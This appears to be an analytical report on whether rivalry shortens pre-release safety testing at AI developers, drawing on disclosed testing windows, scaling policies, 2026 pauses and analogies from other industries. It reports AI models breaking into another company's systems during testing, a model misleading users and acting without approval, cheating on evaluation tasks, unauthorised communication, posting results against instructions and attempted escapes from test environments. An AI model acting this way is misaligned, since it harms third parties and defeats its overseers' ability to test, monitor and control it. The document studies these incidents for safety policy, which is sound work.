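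Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of compliance with either standard in 2026, but the disclosed windows allow a rough check against the European figure. Of the six models in the table that came out after July 2025 and have a stated window, only GPT-5 comes close to 20 business days. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it spent three weeks on the evaluation and may not have had access until the release. The evaluators listed for the two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, had well under 20 business days.

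That doesn't prove that either company broke the Code. The word "most" allows exceptions, and the developers' own evaluators may have had longer.

Published dates also show that OpenAI had only days to consider some outside test results before releasing a model. METR tested o1-preview until 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released it on 12 September, so OpenAI had at most three days with the finished results. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI preliminary results six days before release. OpenAI could have discussed earlier findings while the tests were still running, but three or six days is not much time to investigate an unexpected result.

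### What could a shorter window miss?

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability that testers would take 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day, about 1 in 60, until they succeed. The 60-day average roughly matches the claim that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 after two months, although one such account can't establish an average.

They then have a 59 in 60 chance of missing it on any given day. The chance of missing it for *T* days in a row is 59/60 to the power *T*, which is very close to exp(−*T*/60). The table gives this chance for three windows. It also shows what happens if testing becomes ten times as fast, and if there are two equally common kinds of hazard, one taking 5 days to find on average and the other 115, so that the overall average is still 60 days.

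| Testing window | Chance of missing the hazard | If testing is ten times as fast | If half of hazards take 5 days and half take 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 89% | 31% | 59% |
| 28 days | 63% | 1% | 39% |
| 180 days | 5% | Almost 0% | 10% |

On these assumptions, even testing for the Code's 20 business days (28 calendar days) would miss the hazard more often than not. Automation that made testing ten times as fast could more than make up for a cut from 28 days to a week. But for a week to be as good as 180 days, testing would have to become about 26 times as fast.

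The speed-up must also apply to all the work. If finding the hazard takes an average of 30 days of running tests and 30 days of human analysis, and automation makes only the test runs ten times as fast, the average falls from 60 days to 33, and a week of testing has about an 81% chance of missing the hazard. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times is plausible only if automation also sped up the slow parts of its testing, or if those parts had rarely found anything.

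The formula assumes a constant daily chance of finding the hazard, which is doubtful. Testers who spend the first few days fixing their software find almost nothing in that time, so a short window is less effective than the formula suggests. But obvious hazards tend to turn up early, as in the last column, so a short window catches more of those than the formula suggests. The formula also covers only one team. If two teams each work for a week and their chances of finding the hazard are independent, there is a 79% chance that both miss it.

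Extra testing time may not help if the test no longer works. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with 50% reliability. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. More time might have helped if METR had used it to build tasks that were harder to cheat on.

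### Testing throughout development

Longer testing just before release would also miss harm that happens earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the models' safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and says it has begun moving towards that role. Apollo would benefit from this arrangement, but its point about timing still holds.

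Some outside safety evaluation is no longer tied to individual releases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluation reports that METR produced with developers' cooperation in 2025, but only two between January and late September 2026. METR also carried out broader risk assessments in 2026, one from February to March and another from August to October. A count of days before each release leaves out these assessments and OpenAI's two-week pause in some training in 2026 to strengthen its safeguards.

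## Do rivals cause AI developers to cut testing, and why have some slowed down?

Competition has led at least one leading AI developer, Anthropic, to weaken its safety promises, by the company's own account. There is much less evidence that competition has led developers to drop or shorten particular tests. Although they are close rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and held back models in 2026.

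### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

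Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The change is therefore evidence that Anthropic expected competition to put cautious developers at a disadvantage, but not that a rival had already forced it to cut anything.

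Anthropic also had a reason related to testing. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare it. A promise to pause can therefore put pressure on the people who interpret test results, even if they have plenty of time.

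The old promise also had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version also allowed this when another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

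An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed to do so |
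| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments don't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, where a delay would hurt Anthropic most. By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also said the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this leaves the decision open.

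None of this shows that Anthropic tested its models less. Williams and Freund point out that it kept all its existing protections and began to require a report on overall risk every three to six months. But it dropped one requirement for future models. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now only recommends something similar to the whole industry, at a higher threshold. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

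### OpenAI's exception for rivals

Ten months earlier, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

The exception covers what OpenAI must do about a danger, not how thoroughly it must test for dangers. A developer could run every planned test and then release the model with weaker safeguards because a rival had done so. It could also keep strict written rules but give its testers only three days. Weaker commitments therefore don't prove that a developer has shortened its testing, or vice versa.

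The exception could still affect testing indirectly. If managers expect to release a model regardless of the test results, they have less reason to fund thorough tests. But in August 2026, when OpenAI first judged that a model might have reached its "Critical" risk level, the company slowed development instead of relaxing its rules.

### What departing staff have said

Several safety staff left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and criticised them publicly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety and spoke at a protest outside its office on the day the company went public. Some researchers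 who broke with Anthropic argued that it had itself pushed the industry closer to letting AI build its own successors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends competing at the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a careful company can start a race to the top. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but it describes one way competition for staff could improve safety.

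Senior staff who resign give up money and status, so their concern is probably sincere. But a complaint about a company's culture or plans doesn't establish that the company cut a test because of a rival. A witness would need to identify a planned test that managers dropped and link the decision to a rival. The insiders who described the rushed testing of GPT-4o came closer, but they blamed a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen and didn't establish that a competitor was the reason for it.

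### A deadline that Anthropic set itself

Anthropic has also described a self-imposed schedule that made its tests worse. Its original policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. According to the policy's list of changes, this led teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

One round of evaluations finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) says the extra days improved the evaluations because its teams got better at bringing out what the model could do. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

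This supports the claim that short schedules reduce safety testing (the second link), and it comes from the developer, not an anonymous critic. Anthropic had a motive to say it, since it was explaining a missed deadline and a looser rule. But the explanation is plausible, and the fact that only three extra days helped suggests that the teams were short of time. The deadline came from a safety policy, so the episode doesn't support the claim that rivalry shortens schedules (the first link).

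### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

OpenAI's slowdown began after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed these activities one at a time.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Astra had not been involved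 in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

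OpenAI used some of the delay to run new tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in, together with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after the decoys in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The models differ in many ways, so the delay doesn't account for all of this improvement. But the decoy test was based on an incident in July, so without the delay, Astra could have come out before the test existed.

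OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra to some business customers, with the model's most advanced cyber capabilities blocked (The Next Web, 2026). The release came less than four weeks after the August announcement, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had taken longer than he hoped. OpenAI had not given a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how much later it was than planned.

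### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's internal safety standards, according to *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues* (Kitson, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model sometimes misled users about what it was doing or acted without approval. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as a delay, while other outlets called it a cancellation.

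OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of test results stopping a release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, so the company gave up something valuable. But it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other new models that same month, so it probably lost less by cancelling a follow-up than it would have by cancelling its only new product.

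Customers would soon notice a model that misled them or used their apps without permission, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep it off the market. The cancellation is weaker evidence about how OpenAI would treat a danger that customers would be much less likely to notice, such as a model's ability to help somebody build a biological weapon.

### Delays and restrictions at other developers

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic also built a system to block models' attempts to escape their test environments.

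On 30 November Amodei announced a second slowdown. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November until at least January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

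A CNN report by Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described this as a pause in releases, but the passage that Rojas quotes from Amodei's essay concerns pretraining, and Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. Starting pretraining six weeks late doesn't by itself give testers more time, because the testing window would stay the same length if Anthropic moved every later date by six weeks. Testing would benefit if staff used the six weeks to prepare better tests, or if Anthropic kept the original release date of some other model from cutting into their time.

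Governments impose some restrictions on access to AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. Counting this restriction as voluntary caution would overstate Anthropic's willingness to slow down.

Google provides less evidence for comparison. When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, Nolan described the company as only the second leading developer to disclose one, after OpenAI. Google may not have paused, or it may have delayed models without announcing the delays.

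### Why did they slow down?

An incident is the most obvious explanation for the summer pauses, because both companies acted within weeks of one. OpenAI played this down, telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune (2026) reported. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman based the case for caution on rapid progress rather than a single event. But in September OpenAI said that it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. An incident doesn't explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei said that none had prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

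Safety rules seem to have worked as intended in Astra's case. OpenAI had committed to slowing down at the Critical level before it knew that Astra might reach it, and it acted while the evidence was still uncertain. However, the two-week pause also covered other models, so the rule for Astra can't fully explain it. Anthropic's pauses are harder to attribute to a rule, because in February the company had dropped its promise to pause. In 2026 it was more cautious than its written commitments required.

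One possible exception is Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI greatly speeding up AI research, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic had said the day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, its policy would have required it to delay until it could show that the risk was contained. But Amodei presented the November delay as voluntary.

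A secure lead doesn't explain the summer pauses well, because the two developers that paused were close rivals. A developer loses less by stopping for two weeks if its main competitor has also stopped, which may have made it easier for each of them to pause. These pauses therefore don't show what either would do alone.

Political pressure was also high. After incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, US lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about its plan to delay Astra. A company that expects new laws has a reason to show it can restrain itself. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government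 to help create a way to slow AI development. Their employers couldn't easily ignore them, because AI developers compete for skilled staff.

Customers may avoid a company whose models break into other people's systems, but Nolan also describes the risk that they will leave for a more capable rival. Investors didn't seem to object in November, when Anthropic's shares rose about 7% as the market opened after Amodei's announcement. But rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think about safety.

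These explanations overlap too much for a handful of cases to separate them. The most informative case would be a developer that slowed down without an incident or public pressure while a rival was ahead. We can be confident only that Anthropic's November delay came without an incident. Protesters had gathered outside its headquarters that month, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

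### Delays and complaints that nobody hears about

Both sides of this debate rely on selected cases. A company has good reason to announce a delay that makes it look responsible, and little reason to announce that it shortened a test. Employees who felt rushed are more likely to contact a reporter than those who had enough time. News outlets then choose the most striking of these stories.

Suppose a developer makes 50 release decisions. It delays 5 models for safety reasons and cuts a planned test for 10. The other 35 decisions are routine and go unreported. If the developer announces 4 of the delays and employees reveal 2 of the cuts, the public hears of twice as many delays as cuts, although cuts were twice as common. If it announces only 1 delay and employees reveal 8 cuts, the public hears of eight times as many cuts as delays.

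The 2026 pauses and the accounts of rushed testing at OpenAI are therefore good evidence that developers sometimes accept a delay and sometimes hurry, but they don't show how often either happens. To find out, someone would need a list of all planned releases and tests, including the ones that went as planned. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could compile one if they had access to the schedules.

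### Other reasons for short testing windows

Even where testing windows have shrunk, competition may not be the reason. The table lists what we should expect to see under five explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Competition | Windows shrink when a rival has just released a strong model or is about to, and developers drop tests they had planned |
| Automation | Tests take fewer days but cover as much, and slow studies with human participants keep their time |
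| Smaller updates | Minor updates get short windows and major advances get long ones |
| Scarce evaluators | Outside testing shrinks more than internal testing, especially when several developers release models at once |
| Investors | Windows shrink before financial results or share sales, whatever rivals are doing |

Automation is a plausible explanation for shorter testing windows. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. The goal was to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic compared the system with bounties that ran from April to September 2026 on its safeguards against biological weapons. It judged the result itself, and the system covers only one kind of testing. The system also came too late to explain the short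 windows of 2024 and 2025, although developers had other automated tests by then.

Some testing windows are probably short because the model is only a small update. But a developer that gives testers only a week with a model it describes as a major advance needs another reason.

A shortage of qualified evaluators is also a plausible explanation. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are no well-established organisations for reviewing its risk reports. It also excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, which protects the reviewers' independence but leaves fewer to choose from. But a shortage of outside evaluators can't explain why OpenAI's own preparedness team had only one week to test GPT-4o.

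Pressure from investors is the hardest explanation to separate from competition. A developer may hurry both to win customers from a rival and to report higher sales before a share offering, and both reasons lead to the same launch date. When testers complained in July 2026 that they were getting less and less time to test, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public, but they were also competing hard for customers.

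A rival's unexpected release of a strong model could serve as a natural experiment. Researchers could compare the testing windows that other developers had planned before the release with the ones they actually allowed. If developers shortened their windows after the release without changing the tests or the model, that would be good evidence for the first two links. But researchers would need the original plans, and developers usually disclose at most the final window.

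### Proposals for shared limits

Developers have increasingly asked for rules that would slow their competitors as well as themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. That same week OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for coordinated limits when safety can't keep up, according to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

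On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

These proposals suggest that the companies' leaders believe rivalry puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, which supports the first link. They don't show how much rivalry has reduced testing so far. Leading companies might also welcome limits that make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's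 later six-week delay counts somewhat against his view, though it is much shorter than the pause some critics want.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei has proposed something closer to this, in which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A fixed wait would give evaluators a minimum amount of time before a model starts speeding up AI research, even if a rival was about to release something better. But it would not necessarily delay the model's release to customers, and 14 days is shorter than the 20 business days that the European code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

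## How far do findings from mines, shuttles and drug review carry over to AI laboratories?

A finding from another industry carries over to AI developers if the pressure is of the same kind in both, works through the same steps and leads to the same kind of outcome. Software testing and drug review come closest to meeting these conditions. Surveys of workers are the furthest from meeting them, because respondents rarely decide how much testing a product gets.

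### What has to be similar

A causal finding has *external validity* if it still holds when the people, setting, treatment or outcome change, according to a standard definition quoted in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016). A mine and an AI company differ in all of these ways, but not every difference affects whether a finding carries over. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) explain how to work out which ones do.

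In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighting each group by its share of New York's population.

The same method could apply to testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tight deadline makes a software company miss an extra 2 in 100 of the faults that routine checks should catch, and an extra 10 in 100 of those that take expert judgement to spot. If 80% of its faults are routine, it misses an extra 3.6 in 100 overall. An AI developer with the same two rates, but with only 40% routine faults, would miss an extra 6.8 in 100.

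Adjusting a finding from one company to fit another works only if a deadline does the same damage to each kind of check at both, and statistics alone can't establish that. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying a treatment result from another city to New York, where people have different language skills. Language skill tends to go with age but doesn't change how the treatment works. New Yorkers might score differently because they are older or because they learn the language earlier, and only a difference in age would change the treatment's effect. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. If the two places have no mechanism in common, a finding from one can't be applied to the other.

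Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, describes a good result that did not carry over. A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu provided extra food for children and taught their mothers about nutrition, and malnutrition fell. The World Bank funded a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, malnutrition was as common in the project areas as elsewhere, although carers in the project areas knew more about nutrition. Families often gave the child the project's food and passed the child's usual share to someone else. Many mothers also didn't decide what their children ate, because men did the shopping and, in some households, the mother-in-law was in charge.

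Cartwright sets out four conditions for a result to carry over:

- The same causal principle operates in both places.
- The other things it depends on are present. Lessons can't help a mother who has no food to give.
- People in the new place have the same role as their counterparts in the old one, which many mothers in Bangladesh did not.
- Each step from cause to effect leads to the next.

Williams, in *External validity and policy adaptation*, recommends checking these steps one at a time against the new setting. For a release deadline, the steps are the three links from rivalry to missed hazards and a fourth, in which a missed hazard does harm before anyone fixes it.

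Laboratory experiments on time pressure measure how hurrying affects accuracy, but not how managers set deadlines. Studies of injury records link pressure to harm but mostly can't show what happened in between.

### Six features compared

The last column of the table gives a judgement, not a measurement, of how the effect of pressure at an AI developer is likely to compare with its effect in the older settings. We can't add these judgements together because nobody knows how much each one matters.

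| Feature | Older settings | Frontier AI developers | Likely effect of pressure in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Workers in mines, crews on shuttles, patients in drug review | Mostly users and outsiders | Larger than in mines, similar to drug review |
| How quickly failure shows | At once for a crash, sometimes years for a drug's side effects | Days for obvious faults, much longer for hidden ones | Smaller for obvious faults, larger for hidden ones |
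| Whether agreed tests exist | Set procedures for drug trials and vehicle inspections | Few tests that stay useful for long | Larger on the amount of testing, unknown on hazards missed |
| Whether a release is reversible | No for a shuttle launch, partly for a drug | Yes for hosted models, no for downloadable ones | Smaller harm from hosted models, larger from downloadable ones |
| How much checking is automated | Little in most of the studies | Much of the testing and monitoring | Smaller on running tests, unknown on interpreting them |
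| Whom the pressure acts on | Mostly workers and reviewers, but managers in the shuttle cases | Executives who set dates and testers who must meet them | Unknown |

Miners who skip a precaution may get hurt themselves, which gives them a reason to resist pressure that AI testers usually lack. Caskey and Ozel's results on earnings targets fit this, since injuries rose less where they cost employers more.

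Developers notice some AI failures quickly. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage anger and impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that developers may lack the monitoring to notice when their models do harm. If nobody notices the harm, a shortcut can seem safe, much as O-ring damage seemed safe at NASA.

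AI testers also have fewer fixed tests than vehicle inspectors do. The Next Web (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years are "saturated in months". Replacing them can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that responsibly building a harder version of one cybersecurity test would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. When there is no agreed full set of tests, a manager can drop one without breaking a rule. Schedule pressure may therefore reduce testing more at AI laboratories than elsewhere, although little is lost if the dropped test is no longer informative.

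Deadlines should affect automated checks less than human ones, because software doesn't get tired or worry about its career. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that works in real time to block escapes from test environments and alerts a person. But people still decide where to use such systems, and one decision can remove a check from a whole set of tests, whereas a tired miner skips one precaution at a time. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on the tests involved. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

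People also have to decide what to do when automated results conflict with their own impressions. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, its automated tests and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI didn't blame a deadline, so the case is evidence about the limits of automated testing, not about schedule pressure.

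### Can a developer take a release back?

Customers use a hosted model over the internet, and it runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can change or withdraw it within hours. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing its standing instructions on the night of 27 April, then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version.

Anthropic withdrew a model even faster in 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration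 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

A missed hazard can be less serious in a hosted AI model than in a shuttle in one respect, because the developer can withdraw the model after release, while NASA couldn't recall *Challenger* after launch. But withdrawing the model doesn't undo the harm it has already done. For example, anyone it has told how to make a weapon still has the instructions.

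Withdrawing a model also has a commercial cost. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported widespread frustration, and Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. A developer that hurried a release for commercial reasons might be slow to withdraw it for the same reasons. Managers may also accept less testing if they expect to fix problems later. Schedule pressure could therefore reduce testing more when releases are easy to reverse, even though each missed hazard does less harm.

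Nobody can recall the copies of a downloadable model, usually called an *open-weight* model. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that other people can also retrain these models to get around their safeguards. Testing before release matters more for them because a mistake may be impossible to correct. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for a second time in July 2025, saying it needed to run more safety tests. The delay is consistent with developers taking more care over releases they can't reverse, but it is only one case.

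Most leading models are hosted, so their developers can withdraw a dangerous capability after release, but this protection may be temporary. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the same capability may be available in a downloadable model within about a year.

Some harm also happens before release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another internal model that posted its results on a public website against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems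 during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

A later release date wouldn't have prevented these incidents. Schedule pressure could still contribute to harm inside the developer if it leads staff to train or test a model before adequate safeguards are in place. More testing could increase the risk if the test environment is insecure.

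### From a worker to a board

Production pressure can lead a factory worker to remove a machine guard and a company's board to set an early launch date, but the mechanisms differ. The worker may be tired, short of time and afraid of the supervisor, while the board has time to weigh revenue, rivals and legal risk. The board affects testing indirectly, by approving the dates and budgets that testers have to work within.

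We therefore can't use the average correlation of −0.20 between work pressure and following safety rules to estimate how much a board would cut testing. We may not even be able to infer the direction of the effect from it. The table shows two imaginary companies.

| | Relaxed company | Rushed company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of testers under high pressure | 20% | 80% |
| Checks skipped by testers under low pressure | 10 in 100 | 4 in 100 |
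| Checks skipped by testers under high pressure | 14 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| Checks skipped across the company | 10.8 in 100 | 7.2 in 100 |

Within each company, testers under high pressure skip 4 more checks per 100 than colleagues under less pressure. But the rushed company skips fewer checks overall, perhaps because it has better software or stricter supervisors. Conversely, a survey of testers would find no shortcuts even if executives had halved the test plan, as long as every tester carried out the remaining half perfectly.

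Studies of firms under financial pressure partly avoid this problem because they measure pressure on the whole company, but the outcome they measure is injuries to staff. The *Challenger* teleconference is closer to an AI release decision because Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who had examined the evidence.

Pressure on executives can still affect individual testers. If an executive's launch date halves the time a tester has to interpret a result, the experiments on hurried judgement become relevant. Even a tester with plenty of time can't stop a dangerous run if the warning doesn't reach someone with the authority to act. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed models communicating without permission, but the leaders handling a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI has since said it is introducing clearer rules about when to escalate concerns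 and who can stop a run.

### Which evidence comes closest?

This ranking goes by similarity to pre-deployment testing, not by the quality of the studies:

1. **Software testing.** Companies look for faults in their own products before a release date, and late development can use up the time for testing. Most of the faults aren't dangerous, though.
2. **Drug review.** Experts look for hidden dangers before the public gets a product, and researchers can count the problems that emerge later. But the reviewers work for a regulator, not the seller.
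3. **Shuttle and aircraft investigations.** Managers weighed disputed safety evidence against schedules or sales, but there are only a few cases and all ended badly.
4. **Races between scientists.** Experts with real rivals decide when their work is good enough, but a poor protein structure rarely puts anyone in danger.
5. **Vehicle inspection.** Outsiders bear most of the harm and customers choose the tester, but the test is short and standardised.
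6. **Laboratory experiments on time pressure.** Researchers control the time available, but most tasks take minutes and need little planning.
7. **Injury records.** The pressure acts on whole firms, but the outcome isn't a hazard that testers missed.
8. **Worker surveys.** They mostly measure how individuals behave in physical jobs.

Software testing ranks above drug review here because, as in AI development, the company that wants to sell the product also decides how much to test it. There is still a good case for putting drug review first, since a missed side effect is more like a dangerous AI capability than a software display error is. If AI developers needed approval from an independent regulator, drug review would become the better comparison.

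Overall similarity can also mislead, because two settings can be alike in most ways and differ at the one step that matters. A World Bank blog post describes how Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie criticise the usual advice that a result will carry over if two settings are "sufficiently similar". A study near the bottom of the list can still be the best evidence on a particular point. Vehicle inspections are the best evidence on evaluators who depend on developers for business, and the mining study is the best evidence on well-funded developers.

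Evidence from AI developers would be stronger than evidence from mines, shuttles or drug review, but it can quickly become outdated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings about one version of an AI system may not apply to another. Similarly, the rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024 may be a poor guide to how OpenAI tests models that can break into another company's systems.
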